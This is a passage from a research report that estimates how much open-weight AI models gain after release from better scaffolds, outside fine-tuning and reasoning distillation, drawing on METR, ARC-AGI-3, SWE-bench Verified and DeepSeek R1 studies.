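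The gain of 23 points also depends on how Wei and colleagues made the comparison. The baseline used one attempt, while the best results used several. They chose the best setting for each strategy from its results on the test tasks, which inflates the scores. Each of the 36 tasks is also worth almost 3 points. The 58% was their own measurement, not a forecast by Alibaba, so the gain measures only the error of assuming that the model would not improve.

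Some developers already allow for part of this. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI reported pass@12 on such tasks for its closed models o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither company tested prompt refinement. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

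### Specialised scaffolds against simple ones

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the scaffolds of AI companies' own coding products, which the companies put a lot of work into, outperform a research group's general-purpose scaffolds. It used two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and compared their 50% time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time.

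METR's default scaffold for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5 it was Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice before each step, other copies propose actions, and others rate those actions. The commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, have much longer prompts that include instructions to keep to-do lists, and each company tuned its own for its models.

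METR recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the results and counted how often each scaffold had the longer one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, METR's scaffold, but is not statistically significant. Less formal trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

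METR quadrupled Claude Code's limit of 8 million tokens, or word fragments, in case the limit was holding it back, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also acknowledged that its adapted versions of the commercial scaffolds were imperfect, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. Claude Code and Codex are both designed for a person to check in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

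This comparison is narrower than the one METR made in 2024, because even ReAct lets the model use tools. It suggests that elaborate planning aids add little to a competent tool-use loop on software tasks, at least for models already trained to work in such loops. But among the simple scaffolds, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe in preliminary measurements, so testing every model with the same scaffold may underestimate some of them.

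### When a scaffold discards the model's reasoning

Much larger differences appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

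OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

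ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September. The model has six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
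| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Extra effort made up for some of the lost memory on the standard setup but hardly mattered on the adapted one. The adapted setup was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, its run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard setup. Converting these scores to log-odds would mean little, because they reflect how efficiently the model plays compared with people as well as the share of games it finishes.

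Whether the adapted score is fair depends on the test's purpose. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapted setup to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

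The adapted score is the better starting point for estimating post-release gain. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the adapted setup restored their normal conditions without teaching them anything new. A similar mistake could easily happen with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it decides which text goes back to the model at each step. If its developer tested it in a setup that discarded the reasoning, the first outsider to keep the reasoning might record a gain of dozens of points, most of which would come from the error in the pre-release measurement.

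### Open models in the ARC contests

OpenAI also tried scaffolds on its open-weight gpt-oss during worst-case testing. The 2026 ARC contests show what outsiders did with open models when they had strong reasons to try everything. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they could not call a closed model over the internet.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tested guesses about the rules by making short bursts of moves. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which it could consult after its earlier text had left its context window. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor. For ARC-AGI-2, an older set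 of non-interactive puzzles, agents wrote and tested small programs, and another agent revised their answers. That system scored 87.22.

For comparison, ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, at 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 5.81% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in October 2026. These scores differ from those of Frieder's entry by about 9 points on the puzzles and 70 on the games. Memory and note-taking plausibly help most in long games, where the player has to learn as it goes. But the models and test sets also differ, so we cannot attribute the 70-point difference to the scaffold.

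The entry also changed the model itself. To fit it on the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of the network, stored others at lower precision and used distillation to train the compressed version. One selected submission in each contest used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The scores are good evidence of what a determined outsider can get from an open model, but they don't show how much of that performance came without further training.

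Another entrant, Tufa Labs, won a mid-contest prize with a small open model that wrote and ran Python, treating each game as a programming problem, according to ARC Prize (2026). The team later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, Faisal reports.

Scaffolds can be expensive to run even when they need no training. In December 2025, the best verified system on ARC-AGI-2 was a scaffold that the company Poetiq built around Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% at $30 per task, while the best commercial model without such a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20, according to ARC Prize (2025). Poetiq's system therefore cost almost 14 times as much per task, and because the two systems use different models, the 16-point difference isn't due to the scaffold alone. An estimate of what outsiders can achieve needs to specify a spending limit as well as a date.

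### Do the gains shrink as models learn to act as agents?

There is good reason to expect scaffolds to add less as models improve. Early scaffolds prompted the model to plan, check its work and call tools in the right format. Once developers train a model to do these things unprompted, a scaffold that prompts for them should add less. METR's two studies are consistent with this. METR found an uncertain gain of 8 points on GPT-4 in 2024, and no detectable advantage for specialised scaffolds on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in 2026. But the studies are weak evidence of a trend, because they used different tasks and measures, and the later one compared scaffolds that were all fairly good.

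The ARC-AGI-3 scores seem to contradict this, since some of the most capable agents of 2026 gained about 30 points or more from a change of setup. Training may even make a model more sensitive to its setup, because it learns to rely on the tools and memory it had in training. The gap between the best scores on the two setups was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller gap does not mean that the newer model needed the adapted setup less, because it had already scored 70.3% without that setup and no scaffold could have added more than 29.7 points.

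These findings are compatible if scaffolds help in different ways. Instructions and planning routines probably add less as post-training improves. Keeping the model's reasoning or giving it somewhere to store notes can still make a large difference on long tasks, because a model cannot use information that its scaffold has deleted. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds only some of the time and can check whether it has succeeded. Both conditions held for Qwen on capture-the-flag tasks. Better training will remove this benefit only on tasks that the model learns to solve every time.

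A direct test would run the same few scaffolds, with the same number of attempts and the same budget, on successive releases of one open-weight family. Even without such a test, a developer can separate the causes by measuring the effects of memory and repeated attempts on its own model before publishing the weights. It would then only need to forecast the effects of scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

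## How much have outside fine-tunes added to open model families?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and anyone who does it can publish the result as a new model for others to prompt, give tools to or train further. Measuring how much fine-tuning adds requires picking a released model and tracking its descendants' scores on a single test.

An early case is Code Llama, a family of programming models that Meta released in August 2023. Meta AI's *Code Llama* (2023) reports that the family's best score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was 67%. Phind, a company with a search engine for programmers, fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter version. Its second attempt scored 73.8%, according to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024). That is almost 7 points above Meta's best score, even though Meta's family includes a model twice the size. The gain over Meta's own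 34-billion-parameter models was therefore at least as large.

Code Llama is itself a fine-tune, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. One 7-billion-parameter version outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HumanEval. This also counts as a post-release gain for Llama 2, even though Meta did the work itself.

### Seventeen months of work on one model

The record is much fuller for software agents, because many teams have started from the same weights and reported results on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code, and must write a change that makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

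Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model in the capture-the-flag experiment, in November 2024. The next month, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model scored 7.0% in a public scaffold called OpenHands. It got stuck on 29.4% of the tasks, repeating the same action three times in a row.

Pan and colleagues, from three American universities and Apple, spent about 200 hours of human labour building 2,438 practice tasks from other Python projects. They ran two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the tasks and kept 491 successful trajectories (complete records of an agent's actions and their results). Fine-tuning Qwen on these raised its score to 20.6%. Training Qwen on its own successful runs instead did not help, so the improvement at that stage depended on trajectories from stronger models.

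Practice tasks soon became much cheaper. In April 2025, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) generated 50,000 of them, mostly by inserting bugs into working code. The set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one person's time, not counting the teacher model's runs or the training. Trained on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same Qwen model reached 40.2%. One member of the team worked for Alibaba's Qwen group, so this was not purely outside work. By September, another fine-tune, SWE-Mirror-LM-32B, had reached 52.2%.

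*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) reported 61.4%. The team, from Renmin University and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, took its trajectories from two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. It ran these models on each practice task several times and dropped the tasks they always or never solved. Training on the remaining trajectories brought Qwen to 57.8%.

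Reinforcement learning with real test results added the other 3.6 points. Early in this stage, about a fifth of the runs used up their time without submitting anything, often because the model kept writing more tests. Nearly a quarter of those unfinished runs already contained a correct solution. Song and colleagues fixed this by submitting whatever the model had written when time ran out and giving half the usual reward if it worked.

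Two months later, NVIDIA's Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, got 62.2% from the same starting model. They trained it on trajectories from a teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, a later and much larger Alibaba model. In the first 300,000 trajectories, the teacher could read and edit code but not run it, so they didn't have to set up a working copy of every project. In the next 13,000, it could run code. Training on those 13,000 alone gave 55.7%.

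The most expensive effort started from a related model, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-32B. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent about $1.47 million to build 45,320 practice environments and select about 13,000 trajectories from them. Their model scored 62.4%, nearly the same as NVIDIA's. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 66.0%, or 68.0% when they added another team's data.

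### The Qwen3 models

Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, started higher, at about 23%. Together AI and the Agentica research team raised its score to 42.2% by July with reinforcement learning alone (*DeepSWE*, 2025). They trained it on 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 H100 chips, without a stronger model as a teacher. That comes to 9,216 chip-hours, or less than $41,500 at the rental price in the capture-the-flag experiment. Fu and colleagues list two later fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B: FrogBoss, from October 2025, at 54.6%, and CoderForge-32B, from early 2026, at 59.4%.

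Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is about the same size but uses only roughly 3 billion of its parameters for each token. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised its score from 22.0% to 64.0% by fine-tuning it on 71,498 trajectories from the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2.

The table counts calendar months from each model's release. Pan and colleagues put the starting score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 7.0%, Yang and colleagues at 6.8%, and Song and colleagues at 6.2%. The table uses 7.0% throughout, which gives the smallest gains.

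| Released model | Fine-tune | Months since release | Score, one attempt (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Score with extra attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (7.0%) | SWE-Gym-32B | 1 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 1.24 | 32.0 |
| | SWE-agent-LM-32B (SWE-smith) | 5 | 40.2 | 33.2 | 2.19 | |
| | SWE-Mirror-LM-32B | 10 | 52.2 | 45.2 | 2.67 | |
| | SWE-Master-32B-RL | 15 | 61.4 | 54.4 | 3.05 | 70.8 |
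| | SWE-Hero-32B | 17 | 62.2 | 55.2 | 3.08 | about 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (23%) | DeepSWE-Preview | 3 | 42.2 | 19.2 | 0.89 | 59.0 |
| | FrogBoss | 6 | 54.6 | 31.6 | 1.39 | |
| | CoderForge-32B | 11 or fewer | 59.4 | 36.4 | 1.59 | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (22.0%) | Scale-SWE-Agent | 7 | 64.0 | 42.0 | 1.84 | |

These errors come from assuming that a model will not improve, not from anyone's published forecast. The teams also used different scaffolds. Fu and colleagues ran their 32-billion-parameter model in two of them and got 59.8% and 62.4%, so the choice of scaffold can change a score by a few points, but hardly by fifty.

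Some of the gains look larger than they should because they are measured from a low starting score. Alibaba also published a coding model the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which scored 51.6%, and anyone who wanted a coding agent would have started from that model. Measured from its score, Zhao and colleagues' gain is 12.4 points (0.51 in log-odds), not 42 points.

### One attempt or sixteen

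For the last column of the table, the agent instead solves each task several times from scratch, and a verifier model picks the solution to submit. Anyone can do this with almost any model, including the one the fine-tuners started from, so the resulting improvement doesn't come from fine-tuning the agent.

The result is usually lower than pass@k, because the verifier can miss a correct solution. DeepSWE produced at least one correct solution in 16 attempts for 71.0% of the tasks, but its score using the verifiers was 59.0%. For SWE-Master with eight attempts, the two figures were 76.2% and 70.8%.

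Mixing the columns makes the gains look much smaller than they were. The best published result for the SWE-Gym model was 32.0%, with a verifier, and four months later SWE-smith reached 40.2% in one attempt. That is a gain of 8 points, but on single attempts the gain was almost 20. From July 2025 to February 2026, the headline figures rose only from DeepSWE's 59.0% to SWE-Master's 61.4%, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau. On single attempts the rise was 19 points, though the two were trained from different starting models.

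The two kinds of score are becoming harder to tell apart. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a scoring model compares several possible actions at each step and discards the weak ones. The agent produces only one solution, but it uses extra samples at every step to get there.

### Do the gains level off?

Outside fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B achieved a quarter of their 55-point gain in the first month, 60% by the fifth month and 82% by the tenth. A developer who treated the first month's gain as the total would have underestimated it by more than 40 points.

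Better teacher models explain part of the improvement over time. Zhao and colleagues applied their own training procedure to the older collections of practice tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. Training on the SWE-Gym tasks produced a score of 54.8% and on the SWE-smith tasks 54.6%, compared with 64.0% for their own tasks. The 54.8% isn't directly comparable with the 20.6% that Pan and colleagues got, because Zhao and colleagues started from a newer Qwen model and probably had many more trajectories. Still, the practice tasks available in December 2024 could produce much higher scores than anyone could get from them at the time.

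The gap between students and their teachers has also narrowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the scaffold that Yang and colleagues used, 18 points more than its student. NVIDIA's student scored about 7 points below its teacher's 69.6%. A student can also outperform its teacher. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a web browser, and after reinforcement learning it outperformed a teacher with 235 billion parameters.

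Scores have shown signs of levelling off since early 2026. Within about three months, the three teams working from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 61.4%, 62.4% and 62.2% using quite different methods, one of which cost over a million dollars. On a test of 500 tasks, differences that small could be due to chance.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless report no saturation in their training runs, where scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. That is compatible with a slowdown, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. Ludwig and colleagues measured something similar when they increased the number of code changes behind their first-stage data from 4,000 to 150,000. The score of their 14-billion-parameter model rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, or about 1.3 points per doubling, with most of the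 improvement coming early.

Another possible reason for the flattening is that people moved on to newer models. Peng and colleagues at Microsoft reached 67.5% in May 2026 with a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a method that also learns from the useful parts of failed runs. They reached 69.7% in one attempt with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and 73.0% with a verifier. But by then Alibaba was building much of this skill into its releases. Qwen3.5-27B, from the same family, scores 72.4% with no outside training.

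Qwen2.5-Coder-32B therefore seems to have improved in steps, each following a new teacher or a new source of practice tasks, before progress slowed after about fifteen months. This is one model on one test, and someone may still find another improvement. The slow middle period matters most for forecasting. A three-month horizon would have been too short for either Qwen2.5-Coder-32B or Qwen3-32B.

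### The best derivative and the typical one

All the models in the table are successes that their makers chose to publish. Even among such models, the best scores well above the median. Ludwig and colleagues list fifteen software agents with 32 billion parameters, including their own, and the median score is 54.2%, about 8 points below the highest. Part of that difference is due to age, since the list includes older agents, going back to SWE-Gym.

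Developers rarely name their failed fine-tunes or include them in comparisons, but Together AI is unusually open about its own. Before settling on pure reinforcement learning, the DeepSWE team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the outputs of Claude models in four ways and then applied reinforcement learning to each version. None improved after 100 rounds. Training on the SWE-Gym and SWE-smith tasks also brought little improvement, although other teams had used both successfully.

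Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to raise its SWE-bench score. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to translate programs from C to Rust. Its SWE-bench Verified score fell from 72.4% to 70.6%. The paper attributes the loss to mild catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow subject damages other abilities. The difference is only nine tasks out of 500, so it could also be due to chance.

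The typical gain depends on which derivatives are counted. Among published fine-tunes aimed at software tasks, a gain of 30 points was ordinary for models that started at 7% or 23%. Among all derivatives of a model, whatever their purpose, the usual change on a given test is probably much closer to zero, but measuring it requires leaderboard-wide statistics.

How good a model's best derivative is also depends on how many people try to improve the model. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) examined the entries on two SWE-bench leaderboards and found that Qwen2.5 was the most common open model, and the only model used in 12 entries on the Verified leaderboard. Meta's Llama models have attracted less of this work. Yang and colleagues list a version of Llama 3 70B, trained with reinforcement learning, at 41.0%, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison, published ten months later, has no higher Llama score.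 The published scores don't show whether Llama 3 has less room for improvement than Qwen2.5 or whether fewer people have tried to improve it.

It is also unclear how far the gains extend beyond the test. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) evaluates several of these fine-tunes, including DeepSWE and SWE-agent-LM, on a wider range of coding work, and warns against assuming that benchmark gains reflect better coding in general. Fu and colleagues are more optimistic. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 29 points on HumanEval and 8 on a mathematics test, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU did not change. But they overstate the gains by measuring from the base model rather than from Alibaba's own post-trained version.

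### Developers leave room too

Outsiders can find large gains partly because developers do not exhaust the possibilities before release. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, later improved its own small open model, OLMoE. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a member of the team, reports that the second version of OLMoE Instruct raised the average score on the team's post-training tests from 35 to 48. The team left most of pre-training unchanged. However, the article's definition of post-training includes the high-quality text used near the end of pre-training, so some of the 13 points may have come from changes to the base model and would not count as a gain from the weights first released.

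Interconnects explains such gains as elicitation, meaning that a base model already contains most of the useful behaviour and post-training draws it out and strengthens it. The article compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which stay the same all season while the team makes the car faster by changing everything else. Those who think post-training teaches new skills can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset. Scores kept rising as models were trained on more of it, up to 14.3 million examples, although Interconnects says most of the improvement came early.

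The early gains in the Qwen record fit elicitation well. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues got 28.2% from 500 trajectories, an increase of about 21 points. Using ten times as many trajectories, from a better teacher, added only 12 more points. A few hundred examples can hardly teach a model to program, but they can teach it to stop repeating itself and to use the tools it has. The later rise from 40% to 62% is harder to explain as elicitation, because it took tens or hundreds of thousands of practice tasks and trajectories in some cases, and teachers that did not exist when Alibaba released the model.

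If Alibaba had fine-tuned the model on a few hundred good trajectories before release, it would have learned that 7% was far too low, but probably not that the model could reach 62%.

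## How much did distilling reasoning into open models add in 2025?

The record score for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on software tasks rose in steps, several of which came after a better teacher model became available. In mathematics, one teacher, R1, produced a much larger jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, together with six smaller models that it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models on worked solutions.

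A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, trying an approach, checking the result and going back if something looks wrong. DeepSeek produced this behaviour with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers without specifying how the model should reach them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training alone raised the base model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took more than a week on 512 chips. Distillation can train another model to reason in the same way with far less compute.

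### How a student learns from worked solutions

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems or programming tasks with tests.
2. Have the teacher write several solutions to each question, with all its working.
3. Discard solutions that reach a wrong answer or are hard to read.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.

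For a solution of T tokens, the last step reduces this quantity:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | question, tokens 1 to t − 1)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token at 10% adds 2.30 to the sum, and a token at 90% adds 0.11. Training therefore raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word, including words such as "wait" that begin a check. This requires only the teacher's text, so even a closed model can serve as a teacher if its provider shows the model's reasoning.

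DeepSeek's set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code, with solutions from an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other ordinary uses. DeepSeek says creating the data cost about $10,000. It trained each student on the set two or three times, without reinforcement learning.

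### DeepSeek's six students

Nearly all the work of this period uses three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
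|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

DeepSeek's comparison lists no scores for the student models before distillation, but two other teams tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) reports 26.7% on AIME 2024, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) reports 16.5%, 79.4% and 48.0% on the same tests.

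The ten-point disagreement on AIME comes at least partly from how the two groups ran the test. Muennighoff and colleagues ran it once, and the model solved 8 of the 30 problems, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek averaged 64, so Ye and colleagues' lower figure is more comparable to DeepSeek's results. Scores from single runs on so few problems vary a great deal. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs of the 14-billion-parameter student, which scored between 56.7% and 80.0% and averaged 70.0%, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure.

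Distillation therefore added 46 points on AIME (1.98 in log-odds) to the 32-billion-parameter model if measured from the higher starting score, or 56 points (2.60) from the lower one. Measured from Muennighoff and colleagues' scores, the gain was 10.3 points on MATH-500 and 13.1 on GPQA. In log-odds, the gain was larger on MATH-500 (1.15) than on GPQA (0.53), because distillation removed almost two-thirds of the model's errors on MATH-500 and only about a quarter on GPQA.

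### The same base without a teacher

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to over five million answers in total.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter base | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, a coding test (%) |
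|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The hypothetical example of Model M needed this comparison between what a model can gain by itself and what it gains with a stronger teacher. On AIME, reinforcement learning put the model 20 points above the score Muennighoff and colleagues reported for Alibaba's own version. Distilling from a stronger teacher raised the score another 26 points and took much less computation to train the student.

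DeepSeek's formula suggests one reason for the difference. If r is the reward for an answer, the training signal for that answer is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model shifts towards the right answers. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, but a teacher that can solve it still supplies a solution to learn from.

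### A thousand examples or fewer

Within weeks, two teams got much of the gain from about a thousandth of the data.

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions and had Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model solve them. They removed questions with formatting faults and any that Qwen2.5 could already answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At the rental price in the capture-the-flag experiment, that would cost about $30, excluding the cost of making and selecting the data.

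The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. The team then kept it from finishing too early by deleting its end-of-thinking marker and adding the word "Wait", which raised the score to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. For this last gain, they changed how they ran the model, not its weights.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on a thousand selected questions gave 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for a thousand picked at random. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3%, which was not reliably better than the result from the selected thousand.

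In the LIMO ("less is more") project, Ye and colleagues trained a model on only 817 examples. It reached 57.1% on AIME 2024, 94.8% on MATH-500 and 66.7% on GPQA. They selected the examples by filtering tens of millions of candidate problems, partly by how difficult they were for R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student. When they trained on different solutions to the same 500 problems, the best-organised and most carefully checked solutions produced an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst.

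Neither model reached DeepSeek's 72.6% on AIME. A tester with a thousand good examples would have found more than half of the eventual gain, but the result would still have been about 16 points below DeepSeek's.

### More than a million examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a public reasoning dataset and used the results to assemble 1.2 million examples for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table covers their four generations of data. Its first row is their comparison model without reasoning training, which appears to be the starting model.

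| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on AIME 2024 from 17,000 examples, while Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter Bespoke model trained on the same number at 63.3%. The smaller model needed far more data, but the later sets also had better questions, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole rise. The AIME 2025 column is useful because the competition took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, whose training data may have contained some older test questions.

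Two of the findings contradict the usual practice of discarding wrong answers and choosing the highest-scoring teacher. Discarding wrong answers did not help, because none of the filters that Guha and colleagues tried clearly beat training on everything. This fits with s1, whose 1,000 solutions were only 53.6% correct. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher, producing better students than R1 despite scoring 8 points lower on GPQA. Forecasters therefore can't predict with much confidence how good a teacher's students will be from its test score alone.

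Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model by 20.5 points on GPQA. But they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, OpenThinker3's lead is less than 5 points.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek chose not to train its distilled models with reinforcement learning. It wrote that adding this stage "could substantially boost model performance" and left the work to other researchers. This is a rare case of a developer predicting a post-release gain for its own models, but DeepSeek didn't estimate how large the gain would be.

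DeepScaleR is the best-known test of that prediction. It applied reinforcement learning to the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the student's AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, a gain of 14.2 points, or 0.62 in log-odds. Its MATH-500 score rose from 83.9% to 87.8%. Larger students also improved on AIME 2024. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B rose from 55.5% to 69.8%, and Skywork's 32-billion-parameter model rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly matching R1's 79.8%.

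Most attempts were less successful. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter student that had been trained further with reinforcement learning, and found that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across the tests. The makers of one model, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Two others improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, which suggests that their makers had fitted them to the older test. DeepSeek's prediction therefore held for the best derivative but was mostly wrong for a typical one.

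### Little gain on facts

Reasoning helps a model use what it has learned, but it can't produce a date or name that the model never learned. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2%, while the model without reasoning training scored 12.7%. None of the eight reasoning models in that comparison scored above 12.4%.

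R1 shows the same pattern. DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, so the two differ mainly in post-training. R1 scored 40.6 points higher than V3 on AIME 2024 but only 5.2 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 24.9%). On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 4.3 points lower.

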